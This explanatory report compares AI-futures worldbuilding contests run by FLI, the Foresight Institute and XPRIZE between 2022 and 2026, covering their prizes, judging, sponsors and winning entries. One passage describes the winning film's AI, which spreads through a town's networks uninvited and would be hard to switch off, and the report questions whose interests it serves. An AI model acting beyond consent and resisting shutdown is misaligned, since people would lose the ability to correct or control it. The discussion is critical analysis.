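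| "Crossing Points", second | Several | Owners under heavy regulation | Limited access | They compete in virtual wars | Most manual jobs disappear |
| "Digital Nations", third | More than 1,000 AGIs | The AGIs themselves | A caring upbringing and a dislike of rapid self-improvement | Digital nations grow up beside them | Most Tongans lose their homes |
| "Hall of Mirrors", third | One AGI and many narrow systems | DeepMind | Isolation of the AGI | The US government weakens; China's stays strong | People lose a shared reality; the dollar collapses |
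| "AI for the People", third | Several | FLI does not say | FLI names none | Citizens chosen by lottery help make laws | FLI names nothing |
| "Computing Counsel", third | Many | FLI does not say | FLI names none | FLI describes no change | The internet as people know it ends; some people become addicted to art |

The prizewinners disagreed on whether one AI or many would be safer. In four of the eight worlds, a single organisation or system controls the most advanced AI: "To Light", "Core Central", "Peace Through Prophecy" and "Hall of Mirrors". Governments agree to this in the first three, while "Hall of Mirrors" relies on a careful company and an uninformed public. "Digital Nations" is the only world that has many independent AGIs and explains why they are safe, and it attributes their safety entirely to their psychology.

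The last two rows have gaps because FLI's accounts are brief. Both teams had to answer a prompt about keeping AGI under control, so the gaps don't mean they ignored the issue.

Every team that relied on an international agreement won first or second prize. The judges may have found such agreements more convincing than the alternatives, or the teams that chose them may have written better entries. FLI did not publish scores, and eight worlds are too few to tell.

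States survive until 2045 in every world for which FLI describes their fate, which is unsurprising because the ground rules required a steady balance between the US, the EU and China. "Hall of Mirrors" won a prize even though it stretches that rule considerably, since elected officials in its US can hardly do anything. Something also gets worse in at least seven of the eight worlds, which FLI's prompt about lost human rights may have encouraged.

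The table covers only 8 of the 144 entries, and FLI's staff and the judges selected them, so it can't show what the teams as a whole believed. If half of the other 136 entries had trusted competing companies to keep AGI safe, and the judges had found this unconvincing, the table would look the same.

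## What came of the 2022 contest

The judges' ranking also determined which worlds the Future of Life Institute (FLI) publicised. Jones (2022) announced the winners and a video about them on 1 July in *FLI June 2022 Newsletter*. Readers could still comment on the worlds, but could no longer affect the prizes. FLI put the winning entries on a website and opened a discussion channel on Discord. More than a year later, it returned to the worlds in a podcast series called "Imagine a World".

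### The podcast

The Future of Life Institute released the series between 5 September and 17 October 2023, with two episodes on the first day and one each week after that. The eight episodes, one for each winning world, run 51 to 64 minutes each and about seven and three quarter hours in total. Guillaume Riesen interviewed one or two members of each team. The episode titles are questions, such as "What if AI enabled us to communicate with animals?"

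In the episode about "To Light", Riesen summarised the world and asked Mako Yass how its inventions worked. They discussed the danger of AI that nobody can switch off, compared the world with films such as *The Matrix*, and talked about the effect Yass hoped "To Light" would have. Riesen ended by asking listeners whether they would want to live in worlds like these.

The Future of Life Institute changed its description of the series slightly before the launch. In the trailer, it said that AI and other technologies were helping to make the imagined world "more peaceful, happy and equal". For the finished series, it said instead that humanity had averted the risks from advanced AI, as well as climate disaster and major wars. The later description fits the eight worlds better, since people in "Hall of Mirrors" are far from equal and can't agree on what is real.

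FLI said in every episode that it did not endorse the ideas presented. It said it hoped to "grow the conversation about what futures people get excited about", and warned that listeners might not choose to live in some of the worlds. It could hardly have endorsed all eight worlds, because they contradict one another. For example, "Core Central" has one AGI for the whole planet, while "Digital Nations" has more than 1,000.

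Because FLI stayed neutral, a listener could hear Yass explain how to inspect an AI's expectations, and Michael Vassar explain why a company might lock its AGI away, without learning what FLI thought of either plan. FLI advises governments on AI, so its opinion would have been useful.

It is unclear how many people listened to the series. FLI's newsletter had more than 40,000 subscribers when it announced the series in *'Imagine A World' is out today!*. The hosting site Zencastr showed 241 plays for the first episode on FLI's main podcast feed about a year after its release. It showed 56 for the second episode, 33 for the third, and 78 for the one about "To Light" after about two years.

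These numbers are very small, but Zencastr does not explain what its counter covers. FLI also offered the series on Spotify, Apple Podcasts and YouTube, so the audience could be many times larger. If 1% of newsletter subscribers had played an episode, it would have had 400 listeners, slightly more than the number of people who entered the contest.

### The plans of 2022

In its launch post, *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote that it was still debating how to change attitudes to the future on a larger scale. It mentioned film projects and published stories only as options, so dropping them would not have broken a promise.

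On its project page, the Future of Life Institute lists the podcast and "other media engagement work" but does not describe that work or mention a film or published story. In the podcast notes, it offered scientific advice to storytellers and gave an address for anyone who wanted to collaborate with the teams. That could help a screenwriter who already had a project, but it is a much smaller step than commissioning a film.

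The interviews on "Imagine a World" also consist mostly of authors explaining their decisions, though FLI had wanted vivid pictures of a good future. Reading all 16 of the winning teams' short stories aloud at 150 words a minute would take less than two hours, a quarter of the length of the interviews. FLI could have added such readings cheaply, and listeners could then have spent some time inside the worlds before hearing how the teams made them.

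### What the organisers and entrants concluded

Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova explained the contest at length on two podcasts, FLI's own, recorded in February 2022, and the Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope Podcast*, which Jones dates to April. Both interviews took place before the judges had chosen the winners, so they are evidence of the pair's hopes rather than of the contest's results. Jones reported at the start of May that the team, led by Yelizarova, "couldn't be happier" with the number and range of entries, but this isn't evidence of the entries' effect either.

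Both organisers stayed involved in worldbuilding after the contest. Aguirre gave a talk in a worldbuilding course run by the Foresight Institute, which was also set in 2045. Yelizarova went on to manage projects in FLI's Futures program, which uses scenario planning, worldbuilding and the design of institutions. They presumably still thought worldbuilding worthwhile, but this doesn't show what they thought the contest had achieved.

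In his Future of Life Institute (FLI) interview with Yass, Riesen said he found the variety of good futures interesting and thought the stories avoided many of the usual plots about AI simply by being positive. He also mentioned that a lot of the worlds included some form of universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody. He gave no count, and FLI's prompt about inequality probably encouraged teams to think of such payments. People at FLI have said little else about the entries as a group.

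Yass gave the clearest account of what an entrant had learned. Before the contest, he had seen no solution to the geopolitical side of AI risk and had hoped that companies would do the right thing. The prize led him to look for a solution, and he came up with one in which researchers frighten governments into cooperating by showing them an AI's predictions. He stressed that it might not work. He thought people who never ask in detail what an ambitious outcome would require end up with a very narrow idea of what is possible.

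He also thought the strict rules had helped. Because other people had called the task impossible, he expected anything that met the conditions to be surprising. He thought a well-stated problem takes you most of the way to a useful solution. This is a reasonable reply to readers who thought the ground rules would produce only dishonest stories, since at least one person who shared their worries about AI found that the rules led him to a better question.

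Yass's testimony has limits because he had won $20,000 and was talking to the organisation that paid him. Riesen also asked fairly leading questions. When asked whether it would help to have more thinkers do the same exercise, Yass replied "Absolutely". Far more people spent weeks on an entry and won nothing, and they might have answered differently.

Yass was less sure what should come next. He wanted more stories about the conflicts that stop governments from being open with each other, since he did not trust diplomats to describe them honestly. He also wanted people to reason better about how technology and politics affect each other. His example was surveillance, which he expected to become more common. One country might become a police state, while another might watch its officials as closely as its citizens and hold them to account. A worldbuilder who described widespread surveillance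 in 2045 would therefore also need to describe its political effects.

Tracey Kamande, from the Nairobi team, thought that trying to imagine realistic futures could help people live more deliberately and learn more about what is going on in the world. Jackson Wagner still believed after the contest that experiments with new institutions deserved more attention than they got. CSER announced its team's prize but did not say what the researchers had learned from taking part.

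### Attitudes to the future

FLI's goal of encouraging people to think more positively is the hardest of the four to check. The contest got 352 people to spend time imagining a hopeful future, and some of them, like Yass, changed their minds about what might be possible. But people who enter such a contest are already willing to imagine a good outcome, and FLI wanted to reach the much larger public that gets its picture of AI from films.

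To measure an effect on that public, FLI would have needed to ask people about the future before and after they encountered one of the worlds, and to ask a similar group who had not. Its feedback form could show whether readers liked a world but not whether it had changed their outlook. FLI's project page lists the number of teams, countries and finalists but no survey results or evaluation of the contest. The play counts don't help much, because someone can finish an episode about "Hall of Mirrors" feeling worse than before.

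### Policy ideas and new projects

FLI hoped that the entries would give it policies to investigate and perhaps advocate. In its accounts of the contest, it names no policy that it adopted from an entry. On the project page, it still expressed hope that the worlds would inspire real initiatives.

The worlds contained ideas that someone could have taken up. In the Cambridge team's world, which CSER calls "Meraki", a new United Nations agency employs officers who check that the central AI system takes account of values from many cultures. A real agency could start by checking the AI systems that governments already use. It would need to be more independent than the fictional agency, which an AI system created, because an AI system that sets up its own inspectors may choose ones who suit it.

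Yass's proposal shows how hard it would be to trace an influence even if there had been one. He told Riesen that the inspections he proposed would probably be the same project as existing research on explaining what happens inside AI systems. A laboratory that one day asks a model what it secretly expects may have got the idea from that research without hearing of "To Light".

The 2022 entries can't have been the origin of the Windfall Trust, the likeliest candidate for a practical result of the contest, because a fund of that name had already appeared in the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) briefing for its 2019 summit. According to her FLI staff biography, Anna Yelizarova leads the trust and oversees research on the economic effects of AGI. Another FLI biography of her mentions the trust beside the worldbuilding contest, which she also led. The entries might have strengthened her interest,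 especially if many of them depicted AI's profits being shared, but FLI does not claim this in either biography.

### New collaborators

FLI also wanted to meet talented people outside its existing network, particularly artists and writers. The contest reached some of them. The eight winning teams had 28 members, including a comic artist, a graphic designer, a science educator, a civil servant and a co-creator of Occupy Wall Street.

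The largest prizes mostly went to people already close to the AI safety community. Five of the seven Cambridge researchers worked with a centre that studies existential risk, Wagner was active on the Effective Altruism Forum, and Yass already knew the arguments about AI risk well. Several of the prompts concerned arms races and keeping AGI under control, so the contest favoured people who had thought about these problems for years and was not the best way to find novelists.

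After the contest, FLI interviewed 12 of the 28 winners for the podcast and invited listeners to write in if they wanted to work with the teams. FLI does not report hiring an entrant, funding a project, or matching a team with a film-maker in its accounts of the contest. These may have happened without an announcement, since organisations rarely publish how they met the people they work with.

### Messaging

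The last goal was to improve how FLI talked about risk. In 2022 it argued that warnings work better alongside a positive picture, and it hoped to take such pictures from the winning worlds. Riesen repeated the argument in his interview with Yass, saying that risk communication is "at its most powerful when it's paired with hope".

For a short time, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) used its newsletter to promote a podcast about what people might gain if AI development went well, alongside material on pausing or regulating it. The issue that launched the podcast also covered polls showing widespread concern about AI and support for regulation. A later issue announced new episodes alongside an article marking six months since FLI's open letter of March 2023, which had called for a six-month pause on large-scale AI experiments.

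It is much less clear that the contest's worlds changed the warnings. If they had, the warnings would have described, for example, the treatments or free time that careful development could bring, and used them to explain why people should accept delay now. In its announcements, FLI presents the podcast as a separate item.

The winning worlds also fit awkwardly with a message of hope. In "To Light", "Core Central" and "Peace Through Prophecy", governments cooperate because something scares them. When Yass said that many writers depict disasters because they think this motivates people, Riesen pointed out that the inspection in Yass's own story, "To Light", works the same way.

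### The 2024 contest on superintelligence

For its next documented creative contest, *Superintelligence Imagined*, the Future of Life Institute asked directly for frightening stories. It asked entrants to help an audience answer the question "What is superintelligence, and how might it threaten humanity?" It defined superintelligence to include both a single very powerful system and many weaker ones working together.

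FLI gave its reasons in the brief. Large companies, including Meta and OpenAI, had recently reaffirmed their commitment to building AI more capable than people and were investing heavily in it. Surveys suggested that the public was concerned about AI, but FLI thought public discussion rarely dealt with the basic problem, which it argued was that people should expect to lose control by default if they create agents more capable than humans in every way. It cited a survey in which AI researchers gave a 10% chance of such a system by 2027, but noted that the question was about "High-Level Machine Intelligence", a related but separate term.

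| | 2022 contest | 2024 contest |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A good world in 2045 and the way to it | Superintelligence and its dangers |
| What to submit | A timeline, two stories, answers to prompts and a media piece | One work in any medium |
| Main requirement | Plausible, aspirational and consistent with the ground rules | Conveys the risks effectively to the chosen audience |
| Prizes | 18 ranked prizes of $1,000 to $20,000, plus discretionary prizes | Five prizes of $10,000 |
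| Teams | The prize grew with the size of the team | Members divided a fixed prize |

FLI still required scenarios to be plausible, and said that unrealistic risks would not persuade anyone to take the issue seriously. It recommended reading both sides, including sceptical articles, because entrants might need to answer their audience's doubts. It also suggested researching their audience, testing a prototype and using the feedback. FLI gave no such advice in its 2022 launch post, when it was the main audience for the teams' answers about policy.

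The new format also dealt with the problem of distribution. FLI gave credit for works that could spread widely, such as a website that works on a phone or a text in several languages. Entrants kept their copyright but gave FLI a permanent free licence to host and share their work. In 2022 FLI would have had to find film-makers to turn a worldbuild into something that most people would watch. Under the new format, entrants could submit a film themselves, and "Writing Doom", a short film about the danger of AI rather than its benefits, won the grand prize.

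The 2022 and 2024 contests are compatible in principle. FLI wrote that people would lose control of superintelligence "by default", which leaves open that they could keep it with enough effort, and the 2022 entrants had to describe that effort. But the 2024 brief is in some tension with FLI's earlier advice about communication. In 2022 FLI worried that vivid warnings could turn people against a technology, but in 2024 it judged entries above all by how well they conveyed the risks and did not ask for a hopeful counterpart.

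FLI did not mention the 2022 contest in the brief or explain why it had moved from good futures to dangers. It may have thought the danger had become more urgent, found warnings more effective, or treated the contests as unrelated projects. In 2022 the organisers had also talked of using the worldbuilding contest as a starting point for scenarios with more radical assumptions about AI, but the 2024 contest did not take up that plan. FLI's 2025 creative contest was tied to "Keep the Future Human", an essay by Aguirre.

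## Later prizes from the Foresight Institute and XPRIZE, 2024 to 2026

While the Future of Life Institute (FLI) moved on to contests about danger, other organisations kept paying people to imagine good futures. The Foresight Institute shortened the worldbuilding format and taught it to beginners. XPRIZE offered far more money for three-minute films. FLI still funded the Foresight Institute's work. According to FLI's page *Foresight Institute* (2026), it recommended a $485,000 grant to expand Existential Hope, the Foresight Institute's programme for collecting possible and desirable futures. That is more than three times the most FLI could have paid out in prizes in 2022.

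### The Foresight Institute's first contest

By 2024 the Foresight Institute had run a worldbuilding challenge set in 2045, like FLI's, and had interviewed the winners for its podcast. In the notes to *Existential Hope Worldbuilding*, the episode about the runner-up, the institute argued that building a detailed scenario prompts people to ask what they could do now to bring it about. Planners call this backcasting, which means starting from the outcome they want and working backwards to the present.

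First prize went to "Cities of Orare", whose main mechanism is a kind of AI-driven prediction market called Orare. These markets pool what many people know and help governments choose policies, and they spread across Africa and then further. "Peace Through Prophecy", by Jackson Wagner's team, had given prediction markets a similar job, but adding AI could make them more useful for small, local questions. Hardly any human trader would study whether a new clinic would reduce infant deaths in one district, because there is so little money to win. An AI trader could study thousands of such questions cheaply.

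However, AI traders built on the same model would tend to make the same mistakes. A price that seemed to combine a thousand opinions might then reflect only one, and the town could not easily tell.

The runner-up, "Rising Choir", depicts a 2045 in which AI and robots are part of everyday life, helping people work and caring for them. A system called V.O.I.C.E. changes how people communicate and take part in democracy. Any such system has to condense what people tell it into a few positions, because no council member will read, say, 200,000 comments on a plan to close a street to cars. Whoever designs the summary then has a lot of influence over the decision. Citizens could check the summary by having another maker's system summarise the same comments.

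### A prize for a meme

In 2025 the Foresight Institute offered $10,000 for the best meme conveying "a scientifically grounded, positive vision of the future". By memes it meant the metaphors and short explanations that shape how people talk about technology. Its launch post listed some already in circulation, such as the comparison of AGI to nuclear weapons, the description of language models as "stochastic parrots" that string words together without understanding them, and the paperclip maximiser, Nick Bostrom's example of a factory AI given a badly specified goal. The post complained that most of the common reference points are dystopian, and asked where the equally compelling ones were for clean energy, the end of infectious disease or effective global coordination. Anyone in the world could enter. The judges included Jason Crawford of Roots of Progress, an organisation that promotes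 scientific and industrial progress.

The shortage may be due to the difficulty Anna Yelizarova saw in building hopeful worlds. One image can show a single failure, but it is hard to show many things going right together on a poster.

Positive slogans that promise too much also age badly. In 1954 the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission predicted electricity "too cheap to meter", and opponents of nuclear power have quoted the phrase ever since. Requiring the winning meme to be scientifically grounded should help, although a judge can't learn much about the underlying science from a dozen words.

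### The 2026 AI Futures Challenge

The Foresight Institute then returned to worldbuilding with a free course for the general public, made in partnership with FLI. In *Worldbuilding for a Hopeful AI Future*, the podcast episode that introduced the course, the institute's staff said it helps people imagine what AI could do for technology, government, the economy and daily life. Guest lecturers include Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, on who gets to decide AI's future; the economist Anton Korinek on jobs; and Ada Palmer, a historian who wrote the *Terra Ignota* novels, on storytelling.

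The user elteerkers, posting for the course team on the Effective Altruism Forum, also asked more experienced thinkers to contribute. The team wanted more diverse and plausible futures, and hoped they would improve public conversation. The request suggests that the organisers did not expect beginners to supply enough of these futures on their own.

In 2026 the course became the compulsory first step of a $10,000 contest. According to the page *AI Futures Worldbuilding Course*, entrants had to be at least 16 and to finish the course, which takes about an hour and a half. Working alone or as a team, they then had until 30 June to answer open-ended questions on a form and upload images or other media. The best overall world would win $5,000. Five $1,000 prizes would go to the best visuals, transformative technology, transformed sector and institution, and the most inspiring vision. In 2022 FLI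 had asked every team about a new technology, a new institution and a transformed sector, so the Foresight Institute had in effect turned some of FLI's prompts into prizes.

The Existential Hope team reviewed the entries itself, using four criteria:

- **Imagination:** the world shows something new and stretches what feels possible.
- **Ambition grounded in reality:** it aims high but stays close enough to the present that a reader could trace a path to it.
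- **Coherence:** technology, society, daily life and conflict fit together.
- **Hopefulness:** the future is worth building towards, without being perfect or naive.

These criteria are clearer than FLI's two, "plausible" and "aspirational." They also address a gap, since an entry in 2022 could meet both of FLI's criteria while repeating familiar ideas. Reviewers can also use the word "naive" to mark down a world in which every difficulty conveniently disappears, as kokotajlod had wanted FLI's judges to do.

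The rules allowed AI tools, though the world itself had to be the entrant's own. In 2022, a team that filled in the whole timeline had at least spent many evenings thinking about it. By 2026 a chatbot could draft the same timeline in a few minutes with no obvious contradictions, so length and surface coherence were no longer signs of effort. Reviewers would have to pick out the good entries by their imagination and grounding, which are harder to judge. But AI tools also let someone with a good idea and poor English compete on more equal terms. The compulsory course helps a little too, by ensuring that entrants have at least encountered the basic questions.

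The Foresight Institute promised to put every submission in an online gallery, which already held hopeful scenarios by people who had taken the course. These scenarios are set in 2035, ten years earlier than FLI's. The gallery had ten pages of up to eight entries each, so it held between 73 and 80 entries. One was a test of the submission form, according to its title.

The other seven on the first page show some of the range. In "Promptopia 2035", AI is mainly "tool AI", systems that carry out tasks for people and have no goals of their own. "Terra Sustina" is about lifelong education supported by AI. Two of the seven begin with the decline of the big technology companies. In "The Open Horizon Network", the world has moved away from profit-driven digital monopolies, and in "The Dawn of the Living Council", corporate networks have failed and open-source AI has replaced them.

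The page gave mid-July 2026 as the date for announcing the winners, and it does not name them.

### XPRIZE turns to films

XPRIZE usually pays for engineering. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis started it in 1996 with $10 million for commercial spaceflight, and it has since run more than 30 challenges, according to Observer's *XPrize’s Peter Diamandis Funds Films to Challenge Hollywood’s Dystopian Narrative* (2026). It had already run one small contest about imagining the future, inviting music, art, videos and stories about 2050 for its thirtieth anniversary. It announced the winners in December 2024 (XPRIZE, 2024). One winner, Max Calzada Muñoz, described cities with clean air and accessible transport.

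The Future Vision XPRIZE, which opened on 9 March 2026, was much bigger, with $3.5 million on offer. Diamandis told Observer that *Star Trek* had inspired him as a child, and that films and series such as *Terminator*, *Ex Machina* and *Black Mirror* now showed young people only futures they would not want to live in. He hoped one winning film would become a *Star Trek* for them. In March the contest had about 1,000 applicants, and he thought there might eventually be 5,000 or even 10,000. He planned to put all the trailers on YouTube and "flood" it with positive visions.

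XPRIZE's launch announcement, *Lights, Camera, Moonshot*, supports the idea by listing technologies that science fiction imagined early, including handheld communicators, video calls and voice assistants. The list leaves out the transporter and faster-than-light travel, which *Star Trek* imagined just as vividly but nobody has built. Engineers might also have built mobile phones without having seen any science fiction.

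XPRIZE also wrote that it was applying its proven model to storytelling, but the original model depended on a goal that anyone could check. To win the first XPRIZE, a team had to fly a crewed craft to an altitude of 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. No one can measure whether a film shows people a future worth wanting, so the outcome of this prize depended far more on who the judges were.

Entrants submitted a three-minute short film or trailer and a treatment, which is a prose outline of the full film. The treatment could run to 12 pages, including a cover sheet with a synopsis and a personal statement. Filmmakers could use live action, animation, AI or a mixture, but Diamandis did not allow AI to write the script because he wanted the work to have "human spirit and purpose in it". This rule is hard to enforce because a writer could retype a plot suggested by a chatbot without being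 detected.

The brief, as the careers website Internshala relayed it in *Sci-Fi film competition*, allowed villains, danger and real human costs, as long as humanity "ultimately figures it out" through struggle, courage and technology. FLI's ground rules had similarly required a happy outcome, but its entrants had to explain in writing how that outcome came about, which a film can leave out.

The films did not have to be about AI. *Future Vision XPRIZE*, by the innovation writer Braden Kelley, lists his three favourites from the top 50. One is "Somewhere Past Midnight", about two teenagers who meet inside on-demand lucid dreams. Another is "Rock Rider", in which a space trucker hauling an asteroid to Earth finds a stowaway who can prove that humans are not alone.

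### The money

The headline figure of $3.5 million consists mostly of one item, the budget for the winner's feature film. The amounts that the organisers and the press have named are these:

| Award | Amount | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Feature film by the winner | $2,500,000 | Production funding |
| Winner | $100,000 | Cash |
| Four runners-up | $400,000 in total | Cash |
| Ten further finalists | $100,000 in total | Cash |
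| Audience award | $50,000 | Cash |
| Total | $3,150,000 | |

Particle.news' *XPRIZE Opens $3.5 Million Future Vision Prize for Optimistic Sci‑Fi on Screen* reports that the grand prize and runner-up prizes came to $3 million at launch, and that XPRIZE expected to announce another $500,000 in prizes later. The prizes for the ten finalists and the audience award account for $150,000 of that $500,000, and other prizes may account for the rest.

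The $2.5 million is also an equity investment, according to the comics journalist Al Mega (2026) in *AI-Made Sci-Fi Project The Gifted Wins $2.5M Future Vision XPRIZE*. The winner gets a film made and in return gives up part of its ownership and earnings. This is a normal way to finance a film, but quite different from receiving $2.5 million as a prize. The public can also invest through Republic Film and may share in any profits.

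Excluding the film budget, XPRIZE's named cash awards total $650,000, or at most $260 for each of its more than 2,500 entries. FLI's ranked prizes in 2022 came to about $417 for each of its 144 entries, even if everyone had worked alone. A filmmaker with an average chance of winning could therefore have expected more cash from FLI's contest, but XPRIZE's entrants were probably more interested in making the feature film.

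### Choosing five from 2,500

Watching 2,500 three-minute trailers takes 125 hours, and the treatments could have totaled 30,000 pages. Range Media Partners, a talent management company, helped to screen the entries and choose five finalists, and would also help to produce the winner's film. Its experience is useful for judging whether an idea could fill a two-hour film, but its role in producing the film gives it a reason to prefer futures that would sell over futures that make sense.

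Four judges then helped to choose the winner. XPRIZE (2026) named them in August:

- Neil deGrasse Tyson, an astrophysicist who presents science to the public
- Neal Stephenson, the novelist who coined the word "metaverse"
- Mira Lane, a vice president at Google
- Rod Roddenberry, who runs Roddenberry Entertainment and is the son of *Star Trek*'s creator

Half of the judges came from organisations that supported the competition. Google was a partner, and Roddenberry was one of its first backers.

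The public voted separately. The organisers had put a top 50 online by the end of August, and Kelley (2026) explained in *Future Vision XPRIZE* that people voted by comparing the trailers in pairs. This is easier than scoring each film, because voters need only say which of two they prefer. Fifty films make 1,225 possible pairs, so no voter would see more than a small share of them, and the ranking has to combine many people's choices.

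XPRIZE added a notice to its launch announcement saying that people had raised concerns about the judging process and the content of some videos, but it did not say what the concerns were. It had removed videos that did not fit its values from its YouTube playlist, and explained that a partner was managing the review. Leaving the review to a partner was odd for an organisation whose business is running prizes, particularly as the award carried its name. XPRIZE had not been directly involved in the judging until then, and promised to play an active part in the final phases.

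The five finalists presented their films to an audience of about 1,500 at *The Moonshots Gathering* in Los Angeles on 25 September. According to the event page, a film would be "greenlit" that night. The programme also included the final of the Build with Gemini XPRIZE, a $2 million contest for software made with Google's AI, and a session by Cathie Wood, founder of the investment firm ARK Invest, on her firm's "Big Ideas" report.

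### "The Gifted"

The grand prize went to "The Gifted", by an independent filmmaker known as Jeff Synthesized. XPRIZE's announcement in *News + Insights* is dated 26 September, and Google published *Watch the winning trailer from the Future Vision XPRIZE, The Gifted* (2026) two days later. The other four finalists, "Nobody Dies on Mars", "Thorne Protocol", "Senti" and "Slingshot", received $100,000 each.

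"The Gifted" is about an 11-year-old boy who recreates his dead mother in code. The Albanian article *Filmi i shkurtër i prodhuar me AI «The Gifted» fiton garën inauguruese* gives more of the plot than most accounts. The boy works from his mother's messages, voice and diary. The being he creates never gives orders and only asks questions. It spreads through the town's networks and quietly looks after everyone who lives there. *Filmmaker Jeff Synthesized Wins Future Vision XPRIZE With 'The Gifted'* (2026), a summary of Google's announcement, connects the story with the filmmaker's belief that technology's greatest promise lies in empathy and human connection.

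AI also made the pictures. Synthesized did the directing, editing, music and sound mixing himself, outside his long working hours. Google had said it wanted to lower the barriers to making films, and the result supports its case, since one person without a studio beat more than 2,500 rivals. He also won the public vote, sponsored by Snap and worth another $50,000, so the judges' choice did not just reflect the taste of four people with ties to the industry.

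Like "Digital Nations", the 2022 world in which AGIs turn out well because people bring them up kindly, the story shows an AI that is good because somebody made it out of love. A team in 2022 would have had to answer several questions about the system that this competition did not require entrants to address. It was built from one woman's private diary and now works for a whole town, so it is unclear whose interests come first when they clash. Nobody seems to have asked the town whether it wanted to be looked after. The system would also be very hard to switch off, since the boy would lose his mother a second time. The feature film may take up some of these questions, and could be better for it.

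The reviewer in TechRadar's *‘There is nothing like human’* called the trailer perhaps "a stunning technical achievement" but did not want to see the film. The reviewer found the dialogue poor, thought the people looked almost but not quite like famous actors, and doubted that AI could keep characters believable for two hours instead of three minutes.

According to the same article, the film-planning company Filmustage found that Google searches for "movies with no AI" had risen 345% in a month, and searches for "movies made with AI" had risen 112%. The reviewer rightly warned against reading too much into these numbers, because searches for an uncommon phrase can triple in a month without meaning much. But if audiences do avoid films made with AI, a hopeful film about AI that was made with AI will mostly reach people who were already hopeful.

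### Who pays for hope

Much of the support for the competition came from companies that sell AI and from technology investors. Salesforce, a software company, was the presenting sponsor, and entrants met on its messaging service, Slack. The other sponsors were ARK Invest and Xsolla, which handles payments for video games. The donors included Jed McCaleb, who made his money in cryptocurrency, and Ben Horowitz, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies. Google was the "creative technology partner" and named its own film-making tool, Flow, in its call for entries.

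This invites the objection that technology companies and investors are paying for favourable pictures of their own products. The rules make such pictures likely even if nobody asks for them, because every film had to show a hopeful future that technology had made possible. A filmmaker could criticise a technology company, but the film still had to favour technology. The feature film will also demonstrate Google's tools, which would be useful to Google even if critics disliked the plot, as long as the pictures were good enough.

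Diamandis was open about wanting to change opinions. He called the competition "an intentional cultural intervention" in an announcement that the entrant eleprocon reposted. He told Observer that fear of AI was growing and would lead to serious social unrest, and he presented optimism as a way to prevent this. Fortune (2026) described him as tired of doomsday films. He argues that Hollywood already intervenes in the culture by making one dystopia after another, so somebody should pay for optimistic depictions too.

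He has a point about the balance, and FLI made the same complaint in 2022. But Google loses money if people become more afraid of AI, while Hollywood studios lose nothing if people become less afraid. The argument also treats fear as the problem. If AI is dangerous, some fear is useful because it leads voters to ask for safety rules. A campaign that reduced the fear without reducing the danger would leave people worse off. Diamandis could reply that a film can give people hope without claiming that nothing can go wrong, and the brief's insistence on danger and human costs supports him.

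A story isn't false just because an interested party paid for it. FLI has interests too, since it campaigns for limits on AI. Its prompts about arms races and keeping AGI under control steered entrants towards worlds with such limits, and all three of its top worlds had them. But FLI also asked each team which human rights people had lost by 2045, so entrants had to look for drawbacks in the futures FLI liked. XPRIZE's launch announcement contains no such request.

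A fairer test is whether a film could have won if its hopeful future depended on restraint in developing AI. A trailer might show governments closing the largest AI laboratories for ten years while people cure diseases with simpler tools. It would be hopeful and full of technology, and nothing in the published brief excludes it. If it had won, Google would have had to help turn it into a feature film. The judges may well have been willing to choose it, but few filmmakers would have risked months of work on it. Two of the first seven worlds in the Foresight Institute's gallery begin by getting rid of the big companies, which suggests that people do have such ideas when no technology company is among the sponsors.

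XPRIZE could easily have answered most of the objection by keeping partners and backers off the jury and publishing the judges' reasons. It acknowledged concerns about the judging, which may or may not have been about this objection.

### Three designs

The three contests all asked for a good future, but they asked for very different amounts of explanation.

| | FLI, 2022 | Foresight Institute, 2026 | XPRIZE, 2026 |
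|---|---|---|---|
| What entrants must explain | How the world works, including how it kept AGI under control, avoided arms races and distributed wealth | How technology, society, daily life and conflict fit together in a good future with AI | The story of a film set in a hopeful future that technology made possible |
| Length | Up to 5,750 words, plus a timeline and a media piece | Answers on a form, plus media; no length stated | A three-minute film and a treatment of up to 12 pages |
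| Judges | A panel, using comments from the public | The Existential Hope team | Range helps to pick five finalists; four named judges help to choose the winner |
| Top prize | $20,000, or $40,000 for a team of five | $5,000 | $100,000 in cash, plus $2.5 million invested in the film |
| Path from today required? | Yes, year by year | Loosely: a reader should be able to trace one | Not in the published brief |

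XPRIZE offered more prize money than FLI but required less explanation. The larger prize makes sense because films cost more to make than documents and reach more people. XPRIZE's treatments may have been nearly as long as FLI's entries, since eleven pages of 400 words, not counting the cover sheet, come to 4,400 words. But the treatments describe what happens to the characters, and the public saw only the three minutes of film.

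A world set in 2035 is nine years from 2026, so its author can start from existing laws and companies. FLI's entrants had to cover 23 years and invent most of the second half. The shorter span makes each step easier to check, but it leaves less time for slow changes, such as a treaty or a new kind of government, unless the author has AI speed them up.

Mako Yass's idea of inspecting an AI's expectations and showing them to world leaders would have fared very differently in the three contests. Because of FLI's word limits, he needed an appendix to explain it. The Foresight Institute's reviewers would have asked whether the idea could be achieved from where we are now, and might have accepted a one-paragraph answer. For XPRIZE, he would have needed to dramatize it with a frightened researcher, a screen of predictions and perhaps a president, and viewers would not have asked how the researchers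 translated the AI's thoughts.

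## What experiments show about imagining good futures

FLI, the Foresight Institute and XPRIZE thought that popular stories about technology were too bleak and that detailed, hopeful ones would lead people to act. Psychologists have tested parts of this idea, though not with worlds from the contests. In the closest experiments, people described an ideal society, daydreamed about winning a prize, or read short stories about climate change.

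### What the organisers claimed

In its launch post, the Future of Life Institute worried that vivid warnings could turn people against a technology. It reasoned that vividness makes a disaster easier to imagine, and people then react to the fact that it could happen and ignore how likely it is. For example, someone reacting this way would refuse a useful medicine whether its chance of serious harm was one in ten or one in a million, while someone who considered the probability might accept the one-in-a-million risk.

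FLI gave dystopian films as an example of such pictures. Emilia Javorsky, a director at FLI, complained in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that when the institute began talking about AI risk, every article about its work had a Terminator in it.

On its page *Envisioning positive futures with technology*, FLI calls hopeful stories "both compass and catalyst" for progress and says that the optimistic science fiction of the 1960s helped inspire real inventions. The experiments mostly concern the catalyst part, whether hopeful pictures of the future get people to act, rather than whether they help people choose a direction.

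### Fearful and hopeful messages about AI

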